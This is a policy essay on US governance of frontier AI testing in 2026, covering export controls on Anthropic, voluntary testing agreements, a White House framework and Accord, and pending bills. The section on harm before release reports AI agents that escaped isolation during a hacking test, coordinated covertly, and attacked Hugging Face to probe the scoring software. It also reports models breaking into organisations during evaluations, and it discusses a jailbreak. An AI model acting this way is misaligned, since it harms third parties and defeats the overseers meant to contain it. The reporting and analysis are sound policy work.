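On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", wherever they were, access to its Mythos or Fable models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter and described it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published in The Straits Times. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

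Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that evening, including Americans, presumably because it had found no quick way to check every user's nationality. Fable 5 was a recently released version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks.

Accounts of Lutnick's reasons differ slightly. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions, although he cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the letter mentioned the risk of Chinese and Russian military intelligence exploiting the models. These accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a danger without explaining why it had become urgent.

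Anthropic believed the government had acted because of a jailbreak of Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found the jailbreak and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. So the information that prompted the intervention seems to have come from another company, not from CAISI's tests.

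Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. The claim about other developers is largely right if the standard is that no jailbreak may exist, because testers have repeatedly found ways past the safeguards of leading models. But the seriousness of a jailbreak depends on what the model can do once its safeguards fail, so a weakness that would be tolerable in an ordinary chatbot could be serious in a model descended from Mythos Preview.

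The use of export law was also questionable. Export rules are designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas Anthropic's models stay on computers in the United States and customers reach them over the internet. Reddie thought this left it unclear what counts as an AI "export". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

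Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order when Anthropic announced it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

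Anthropic's staff met officials over the following days. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but did not elaborate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

The US government withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, after 18 days. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's announcement that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out preclearance.

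### Do voluntary terms adapt faster than rules?

That spring gives defenders of voluntary agreements their best evidence that agreements can be made faster than laws. CAISI announced agreements with three more developers about a month after Mythos Preview appeared, and revised the two it already had. Congress passed nothing comparable, and a Senate bill to give CAISI a basis in law, without making testing compulsory, had been pending since 2024.

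Any law on frontier models written in 2024 would also have missed some of what mattered in 2026. It might not have provided for tests in classified environments, or for a model that finds thousands of unknown flaws in common software. CAISI could provide for such things by agreement with five companies.

The growth from two developers to five is weaker evidence of speed, because it took 20 months. Google had been promising outside testing since 2023, but for most of that time NIST had no agreement with it to announce. A voluntary arrangement can change quickly once a company wants to join, but nobody can make a reluctant company join sooner.

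The terms also changed quickly in ways that gave the public less. Within weeks, officials took down the announcement of the agreements, cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30, and stopped CAISI's reports. These changes were as easy to make as signing new agreements because neither required a vote in Congress. The parties to an agreement can change it however they want, and the people whom testing is supposed to protect are not parties to it.

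The export-control letter is the hardest case for the argument, because Lutnick was using a law. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, before any of these models existed, and he applied it to two of them, effective the same day. The statute didn't need rewriting because Congress had given the department broad power to decide which technologies to control.

A testing law could work similarly if Congress let an agency set the threshold, much as Trump let the NSA's director define a covered frontier model.

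Defenders can fairly reply that Lutnick acted quickly because he skipped the consultation and evidence that people expect of good regulation, and that a careful law would be slower. Anthropic, which had just suffered most from a fast decision, still wanted such a law. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

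### How voluntary was voluntary testing?

No law required Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI to sign in May, and none of the reporting shows that officials threatened them. Microsoft gave a commercial reason, saying the tests would help it find risks to its Copilot product early. The export-control letter came more than a month later, so it can't have influenced their decisions.

But all five developers already knew that the government could hurt a company it had quarrelled with. Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement over the limits Anthropic built into its models for classified military systems. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued, and Tom's Hardware described the case as unresolved in early June. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced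 AI models* (2026) reported on 1 July that a judge had thrown out the Pentagon's directive.

That dispute was about military use, not a refusal to be tested. Anthropic had been one of the first two developers to sign with the US institute and had given its testers deep access. It had cooperated with CAISI for almost two years and still faced both measures, so the record doesn't show the government punishing a developer for keeping a model from CAISI.

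Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, receives a request in July 2026 to submit Tern under the new order. It may legally refuse, but its managers know that the Pentagon buys their software, that most of their customers live abroad, and that the Commerce Secretary can cut off those customers with a letter. They will probably agree. They may also agree when an official suggests which trusted partners should get Tern first, although the order makes that voluntary too. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such arrangements could enable "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported.

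This pressure is a poor replacement for a legal duty, though it could get models tested when their developer would otherwise stay away. A statute can specify what every developer must hand over and let companies challenge demands in court. Informal pressure depends on how much a company sells to the government or abroad, and on how well it gets on with the officials in office at the time. Anthropic, for example, made its commitment on "releases" while it needed the government's permission to bring its models back, and neither side explained what it had agreed to.

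The pressure can also make the testing worse. Even without a testing law, the export-control letter gave companies a reason to be less open with testers, which is the effect that defenders of voluntary agreements warn such a law would have. After June, a company had to consider that evidence of a serious jailbreak might reach an official who could take its product off the market.

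## July to December 2026: incidents in testing and the White House's own voluntary schemes

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations while being evaluated, so no customer had asked for the attacks. By the end of September, the White House had produced two voluntary schemes: an unpublished framework for reviewing new models and a one-page accord on how companies should check themselves.

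### Harm before release

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated it and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been taking a test of hacking skill. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

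Anthropic's cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. They happened in misconfigured evaluations going back to April, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Politico mentioned another case, a break-in at an Australian government website during testing, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

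Pre-launch government testing is supposed to find dangers before customers or criminals can use a model. In these cases, the damage came from the evaluation itself. Mythos 5 had customers by June, so it may already have been released when it did harm, but none of the break-ins depended on a model being released.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, plans to give its model Tern to trusted partners on 1 September and offers the government the full 30 days of access allowed by Executive Order 14409. Officials would then receive Tern on 2 August. If copies of Tern escaped from one of Larkfield's own hacking tests in mid-July, no official would have seen the model yet, and Larkfield would not have broken any of its promises.

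A testing law could have the same gap. The duty in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill begins when a model goes on the market, and SB 1047 required a risk assessment before internal use but made an exception for evaluation. California's SB 53 does cover internal use, but the summary it requires every three months would not have stopped an attack that lasted three days. To prevent such incidents, legislators would have to regulate how a company isolates and monitors its models during tests. The same rules should apply to government testers, because models also took unauthorised actions in UK AISI's evaluations.

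A duty to report incidents would help only if companies noticed them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at an agent's final answer, but that they have to examine every step to catch a serious mistake. He gave the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake on the way. He said no standard process yet existed for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

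### What outsiders know about the August framework

Trump's June order gave officials until the start of August to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. They finished on time, according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the framework was completed only weeks after rogue agents had broken into real companies. The order came before the July disclosures, so the disclosures cannot have been the reason for the framework.

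On 4 August, White House staff explained the framework to industry. They had invited employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, according to a Wired report quoted in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended agreed to the proposed arrangement.

Under the framework, a developer may submit a new model up to 30 days before its release. The government measures the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks and shares the model with federal agencies and trusted companies. Outsiders can't check whether the 30 days end at the public release, as Wired described, or at the release to trusted partners, as in the June order.

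People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks (*Scoop*, 2026). They said it had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

That exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can't recall published weights or add a filter to copies that other people hold, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. The requirement for state-of-the-art abilities would already leave out weaker models, so the exclusion wasn't needed for that purpose, though officials may have thought that the best open models were too far behind the best closed ones to need a review. The New York Times, also quoted by Masnick, reported that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta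 had worried about tighter restrictions and had privately built a case that open models were good for American innovation. This suggests a commercial motive for wanting the exclusion, but it doesn't prove that the lobbying produced it.

Masnick considered the framework more or less a repeat of Biden's 2023 plan, but Biden's order required companies to report their own test results, while Trump's framework invites them to hand over models. Officials can learn more from a model than from a company's report on it, but they get the model only if the company agrees to share it.

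Under the framework, neither the administration nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even say that the developer took part, CBS News reported on 10 September. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman told Axios, calling the process "productive". Also on 10 September, Anthropic said it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. The framework's reviews cover only hacking, so they do not address that danger.

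### The case for secrecy, and a lawsuit

The White House never planned to release the framework, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported the same decision on the day of the briefing.

The administration argued that some parts had to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a spokesperson as adding that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web made a better argument for secrecy, that publication would show sophisticated adversaries what the government does and doesn't check. It noted that the framework's critics had not answered this argument.

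That is a good reason to withhold the benchmarks and perhaps the threshold, but not how long a review lasts, which agencies take part, whether a developer receives the findings, or how it can withdraw. UK AISI made a similar distinction in 2024 when it described its three tiers of testing without releasing its private hacking challenges.

Wired reported complaints that the secrecy favoured large companies, because smaller developers did not know which models the framework covered. The June order reduces this problem by letting any developer ask whether a model is covered. But a small company that learns the answer late has less time to prepare than a rival that commented on the draft.

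The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the White House to publish the framework, and another advocacy group, Protect Democracy, sued to obtain it. On 7 August Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records, to ask four agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the request was urgent because Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said GOLD EAGLE needed.

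In a court memorandum of 1 September, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the executive branch had asserted "new, undisclosed authority" over frontier models. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) went further and claimed that officials were choosing which companies could release their products. The evidence doesn't support this claim about the framework, which is voluntary, although Lutnick's export-control letter had recently shown that the government could restrict a release by other means. Allen also claimed that officials were choosing which customers got access, and the government's reply later gave this some support.

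The reply came on 30 October, twelve weeks after the request. The administration refused to produce the main documents despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported. The government did have to provide an index describing them:

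- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it on grounds that included national security.
- The record cited for the legal authority is a draft executive order on AI security from 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing. The government claimed legal privilege and other protections for it.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies from 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners cleared to receive a model before release. The government said it had derived the names from confidential customer lists.

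In the messages, companies sent the government lists of customers, and officials replied with the names of those cleared. At least some of this clearing took place before the framework was finished, since the messages began five weeks before its completion and one day before Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5. The companies may have been happy with every name, and the June order provided for choosing partners together.

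The government also claimed that it could not release any part of the seven pages. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark about unclassified material, unless the remark concerned other documents or every unclassified passage fell under a different exemption. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims. A legislator deciding whether voluntary review is enough has no public copy of the pages to consult, as with the 2024 memoranda, whose terms NIST had also kept from the public.

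### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered the executive branch to use it. The Accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of checks:

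1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats.
2. An internal team to make sure the controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

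The first layer deals directly with the July incidents. The companies promised controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" during training as well as deployment. If they keep this promise, the Accord will protect against a kind of harm that a test shortly before launch would miss.

The list of Accord signatories differs from the list of companies that had agreed to government testing. Microsoft had an agreement with CAISI but did not sign, while Meta and Nvidia signed but were not among the five developers with announced testing agreements in May. None of the four layers requires a company to let a government institute examine its model.

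The 2023 White House commitments were less specific than the Accord about who would check the companies, but they made clearer what would follow, as their signatories intended them to last until regulation arrived. The Accord's signatories said only that legislation on these checks might be sensible at some later point, according to The Western Journal. They also promised to carry out the checks whether or not anyone required them.

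The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warned that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, because competitors may not be free to coordinate how they run their businesses. Plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Defenders of voluntary standards seldom mention this disadvantage. A company can answer an accusation of collusion more easily if a statute required it to delay a model than if it delayed after talking to its rivals.

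On 3 December, officials met the signatories to set dates, with SpaceX taking part in place of xAI. According to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls into effect. They committed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

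These dates are soon enough that it will be easy to check whether a company has hired anyone. They are less useful for judging the audits, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. An auditor can use that month to help a company write good standards, but will then have to judge controls it helped design.

### How a company's auditor differs from a government tester

An auditor under the Accord checks whether a company's precautions work as the company intended, while a government tester attacks the safeguards and measures what the model can do. At Larkfield, the auditor might confirm that the software monitoring Tern is switched on, that staff respond to its alerts and that the network blocks outside connections. The government tester would ask Tern for help with a pathogen and try to defeat the filter. Tern could pass the audit and fail the government test if Larkfield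 had designed a weak filter but operated it as planned.

| Question | Outside auditor under the Accord | Government tester under a voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | The company | The government, if the company agrees to the test |
| What do they examine? | Controls, monitoring and detection | The model's abilities and safeguards |
| At what stage? | Controls during training and deployment | Before or after release, when the company gives access |
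| Do they have secret government knowledge? | Not unless officials share it | Yes, through other agencies |
| Who receives the findings? | A committee of the company's board | The company and government officials |

The usual objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. The Associated Press noted that AI companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator. An auditor that expects to lose a client has a reason to soften its findings. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and sets rules for them. The Accord creates no legal requirement for audits and no legal rules for them. Crowell & Moring noted that California enacted laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors, which could make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

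Auditors have an advantage over government testers because they can stay longer. A company can let a trusted firm watch a training run for months. Such a firm could have been present while 1,200 agents were supposedly working in isolation, but government testers with only a few weeks before release could not have been.

The two kinds of checking therefore suit different problems, and a company could reasonably want both. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that encouraging companies to rely on their own evaluators left the government's testers with an "unclear mission". The government could keep its testers on the dangers that need secret knowledge, such as weapons, and let auditors watch the laboratories. But the administration had not announced such a division, and a company that already pays an auditor may be less willing to give officials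 access as well.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

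The force has 120 days to report to Trump, which puts the deadline in the first half of February 2027. Its charter calls for findings on cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times. It also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past their safeguards.

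The administration had ruled out licensing in June, but a reporting duty would be a much smaller burden and would give officials information that the testing agreements are not known to provide. After the first meeting, on 15 October, the White House said that Michael would develop "protocols and mechanisms" for such warnings, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Protocols can be voluntary, so this did not settle whether a legal duty would follow.

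The force also set up a working group, led by Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, on carrying out the Accord. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Both can punish fraud, deception and other breaches of existing law, but they would have a much weaker case against a company that announced it was leaving the Accord and then dismissed its auditor.

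Kupor said that officials were "not just going to sit around and wait for the companies" to report that they had done their work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. That would be much stronger than the Accord, under which the findings stay with the board. But officials would need access to verify compliance, and Kupor did not identify a power that would let them demand access from a company that refused.

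Some Democrats doubted the force would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan criticised the lack of a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the force would bring concrete protections or only publicity. Cairncross's departure soon illustrated Trahan's concern, as he lost his job five weeks after the White House named him joint leader of the working group.

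### The testing centre moves towards the White House

By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in less than three years. It plays a role in the August framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. The administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

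This resembles the informal reporting line to a White House office that the Associated Press described in November. NIST's director was still acting head of the centre, and some of its staff had left. The centre's allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That figure appears to exclude the loan that had raised its funding for 2026 to about $15 million.

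Critics told the Associated Press that the new reporting line could politicise decisions about dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and that officials close to the president might alter or mute a finding that embarrassed an American company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, saw a wider pattern of the administration treating model safety as a matter for secret national security decisions, which overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

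Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House made decisions about AI. This is plausible, because testers who find a dangerous flaw need someone to act on it, and an acting director who also runs NIST has limited time to press their case.

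The centre could become less independent as it gained influence. Its independence was already limited, since it belonged to a department whose secretary, Lutnick, had used its DeepSeek evaluation to promote American AI. But NIST had published that evaluation, so readers could compare his claims with the results. Because the centre's later findings were unpublished, outsiders could not tell whether White House officials were acting on them or suppressing them. Kratsios and Cairncross also ran two of the offices that Protect Democracy had sued, and on 30 October the government refused to release any pages from either.

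## September to December 2026: OpenAI and members of Congress call for compulsory rules

While the White House was setting up its voluntary schemes, OpenAI asked Congress for a law. On 9 September 2026, Lehane wrote on the company's behalf that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". By early December, members of Congress had put forward four bills or drafts that would require some outside check on frontier models.

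Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to the summer's break-ins during testing. Lehane gave more weight to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors by themselves. He wrote that this was not happening yet, but that AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

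### What OpenAI wanted the law to require

Lehane wanted the law to cover testing and independent assessment, cybersecurity, incident reports, national preparedness, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He also thought developers should have to monitor their models for misalignment, where a model pursues an objective in ways that violate what people intended. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during development or testing, its developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

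The list mentions outside testing only in the phrase "common testing and independent-assessment requirements". Lehane did not say who should do the testing, how long the testers should have, or whether they must finish before a release. The June paper he relied on, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), had already given CAISI the main role.

Some coverage made OpenAI's request sound stricter than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed compulsory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the company's demands. Lehane described the gate as a check that OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Astra before wider use inside the company, and he did not ask Congress to impose it on anyone else.

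The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the June blueprint's most important requirements, such as evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that nobody has developed yet. The institute thought the blueprint's list of obligations was really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites.

That is a good reason to phase the duties in. Congress could require access to models first and postpone audits against a common standard until one exists. Postponing access as well would be a mistake, because testers need models to develop better tests.

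### How far OpenAI had moved

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. In 2025 it wanted federal testing to stay optional, with relief from state law for companies that took part. It first supported mandatory testing in the June blueprint. In the September text, OpenAI mainly repeated that position and asked Congress to act on it before adjourning.

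The bigger change since 2025 was in OpenAI's position on state laws. Lehane wrote that until Congress acted, states should "continue to move to fill the vacuum". He listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, although 13 months earlier he had asked Newsom to let a federal agreement count as compliance with rules of that kind. He also endorsed four more California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. He said the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed the company's mind.

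Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. Lehane's September text indicates that one of them was the duty to notify organisations whose systems a model breaks into.

OpenAI still preferred federal rules. Lehane thought the federal government was the right body to require independent assessments because it could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. Kwon had made much the same argument about expertise in 2024, but only to oppose regulation by California. OpenAI now used it to argue that Congress should impose a duty.

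Lehane favoured what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which states converge on similar safeguards and Congress eventually writes them into national law. He also set out this idea in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He did not say whether the national law should override state laws or set a floor that states could exceed. His remark that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place" suggests a floor, but OpenAI could support either kind of law without contradicting him.

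An expert told Fortune that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive. Large companies sometimes ask for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, but Lehane wanted to exempt startups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier. It is more plausible that OpenAI wants to burden a rich competitor that spends less on safety, since a law would make that competitor spend more. Legislators would presumably want that result whatever OpenAI's reasons.

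It is less clear whether Google, Microsoft and xAI support compulsory testing in the US. Their testing agreements with CAISI do not commit them to a position, and neither does the Accord, which Google and xAI signed. Anthropic had already said, after the export-control letter, that it wanted a law.

### States bring in outside auditors

Illinois acted on audits before Congress did, with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which OpenAI supported. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* presented the bill's passage as an unintended result of the effort to stall regulation in Washington.

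The audits begin in 2028, according to *United States*, a guide to the new requirements by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer. Tam calls them compliance audits, so they resemble the audits California's legislators had removed from SB 53.

Two of the California bills that Lehane endorsed would make such audits more reliable. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require auditors to register and meet requirements on independence, transparency and accountability. Both bills had passed the legislature by the time he wrote, and their subject matches that of the laws on validating auditors that California enacted in October.

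These measures increase the supply of trustworthy auditors, but they don't give an outsider the right to test an unreleased model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A state that wanted government testers to see every new frontier model would still have had to rely on CAISI's agreements.

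The Accord's signatories promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, at least a year before the first audits in Illinois. But a company can leave the Accord at any time, and the Illinois audit duty will apply even to developers that have not signed any agreement.

### Four federal proposals

The proposals in Congress went further than the state laws. On 4 December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them:

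- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy;
- the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff;
- a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan.

Under all three, a new Commerce Department regulator would set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a fourth proposal, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. It would send models to the National Security Agency, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported.

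The FRONTIER Act's details below come mostly from the version of July 2026, which Trahan has since been revising.

| Question | American AI Security Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer submit its model? | Yes, to the NSA | Yes, to government evaluators based inside the company | Yes, for approval, with independent organisations doing the checking | The largest developers must let a licensed independent organisation assess them |
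| Which models, and at what stage? | Models that Commerce's rules cover, before first release and after substantial changes | Frontier models, before internal or external use | Advanced models, before release | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the assessment covers the developer's safety practices |
| How much time and access? | 30 days, extendable by 30; the model, plus details of its training, tests and planned release | Continuing presence in the company | No testing period reported | Licensed organisations propose their own methods, which Commerce must find adequate |
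| Who sees the results? | The NSA | Government evaluators | The independent organisations and the regulator | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Can anyone delay the release? | Yes, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | Yes, the Commerce Secretary | Yes, no release without approval | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
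| Who can end the arrangement? | Congress | Congress | Congress | Congress, though Commerce can narrow it by raising the thresholds |

Hashim and colleagues consider only MONITOR a full licensing regime. The American AI Security Act comes close, because a developer generally could not release its model until it had followed the NSA's recommendations. Opponents who call these bills licensing schemes are therefore right about more than one of them.

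#### SAFE and the pace of development

Of the proposals, SAFE would intervene most in a company's internal operations. Its evaluators would test models before staff used them internally, which neither CAISI's agreements nor the June executive order requires. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If such a rule had been in force in July, Hugging Face could have sought damages from OpenAI under it.

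CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much computing and other resources go into building them, and it could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues thought these powers would in effect let CAISI, a small centre, ban fully automated AI research.

The draft's biggest weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues, is how long most of its measures would take to start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Some of that delay may be unavoidable given the missing methods the Institute for Security and Technology identified, but testers could start work inside the companies much sooner.

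#### FRONTIER's assessors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger developers. All frontier developers would have to report on new models and serious incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would face an assessment of whether its precautions were good enough.

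The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, stressed this difference between the two kinds of check. Larkfield's filter is weak but properly operated, so the company could pass the first check but should fail the second.

Under the bill's unusual definition of "good enough", a developer's precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an assessor thinks Tern has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million, and a popular model could easily be worth more than that to its users. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion, and Tern might fail. Nobody knows how to measure such a probability to within a factor of a hundred, so two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts.

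The licensing rules partly make up for this by giving assessors a reason to be strict. Commerce must revoke an organisation's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. Auditors under the Accord face no such penalty.

The July text also let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. The drafters may have wanted to reassure small companies that the bill would never reach them, but this restriction removes half the flexibility an agency is supposed to provide.

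#### State law and the kill switch

The July version would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this ban would take effect at once, while the market for private assessors would take years to develop. It also criticised the bill for letting developers decide whether to release a dangerous model.

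Both criticisms had merit, though the second needs qualifying because the Commerce Secretary could already suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version in which the clause set a minimum standard, so stricter state laws would survive. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had introduced the July bill with her, had not formally joined the new version by early December.

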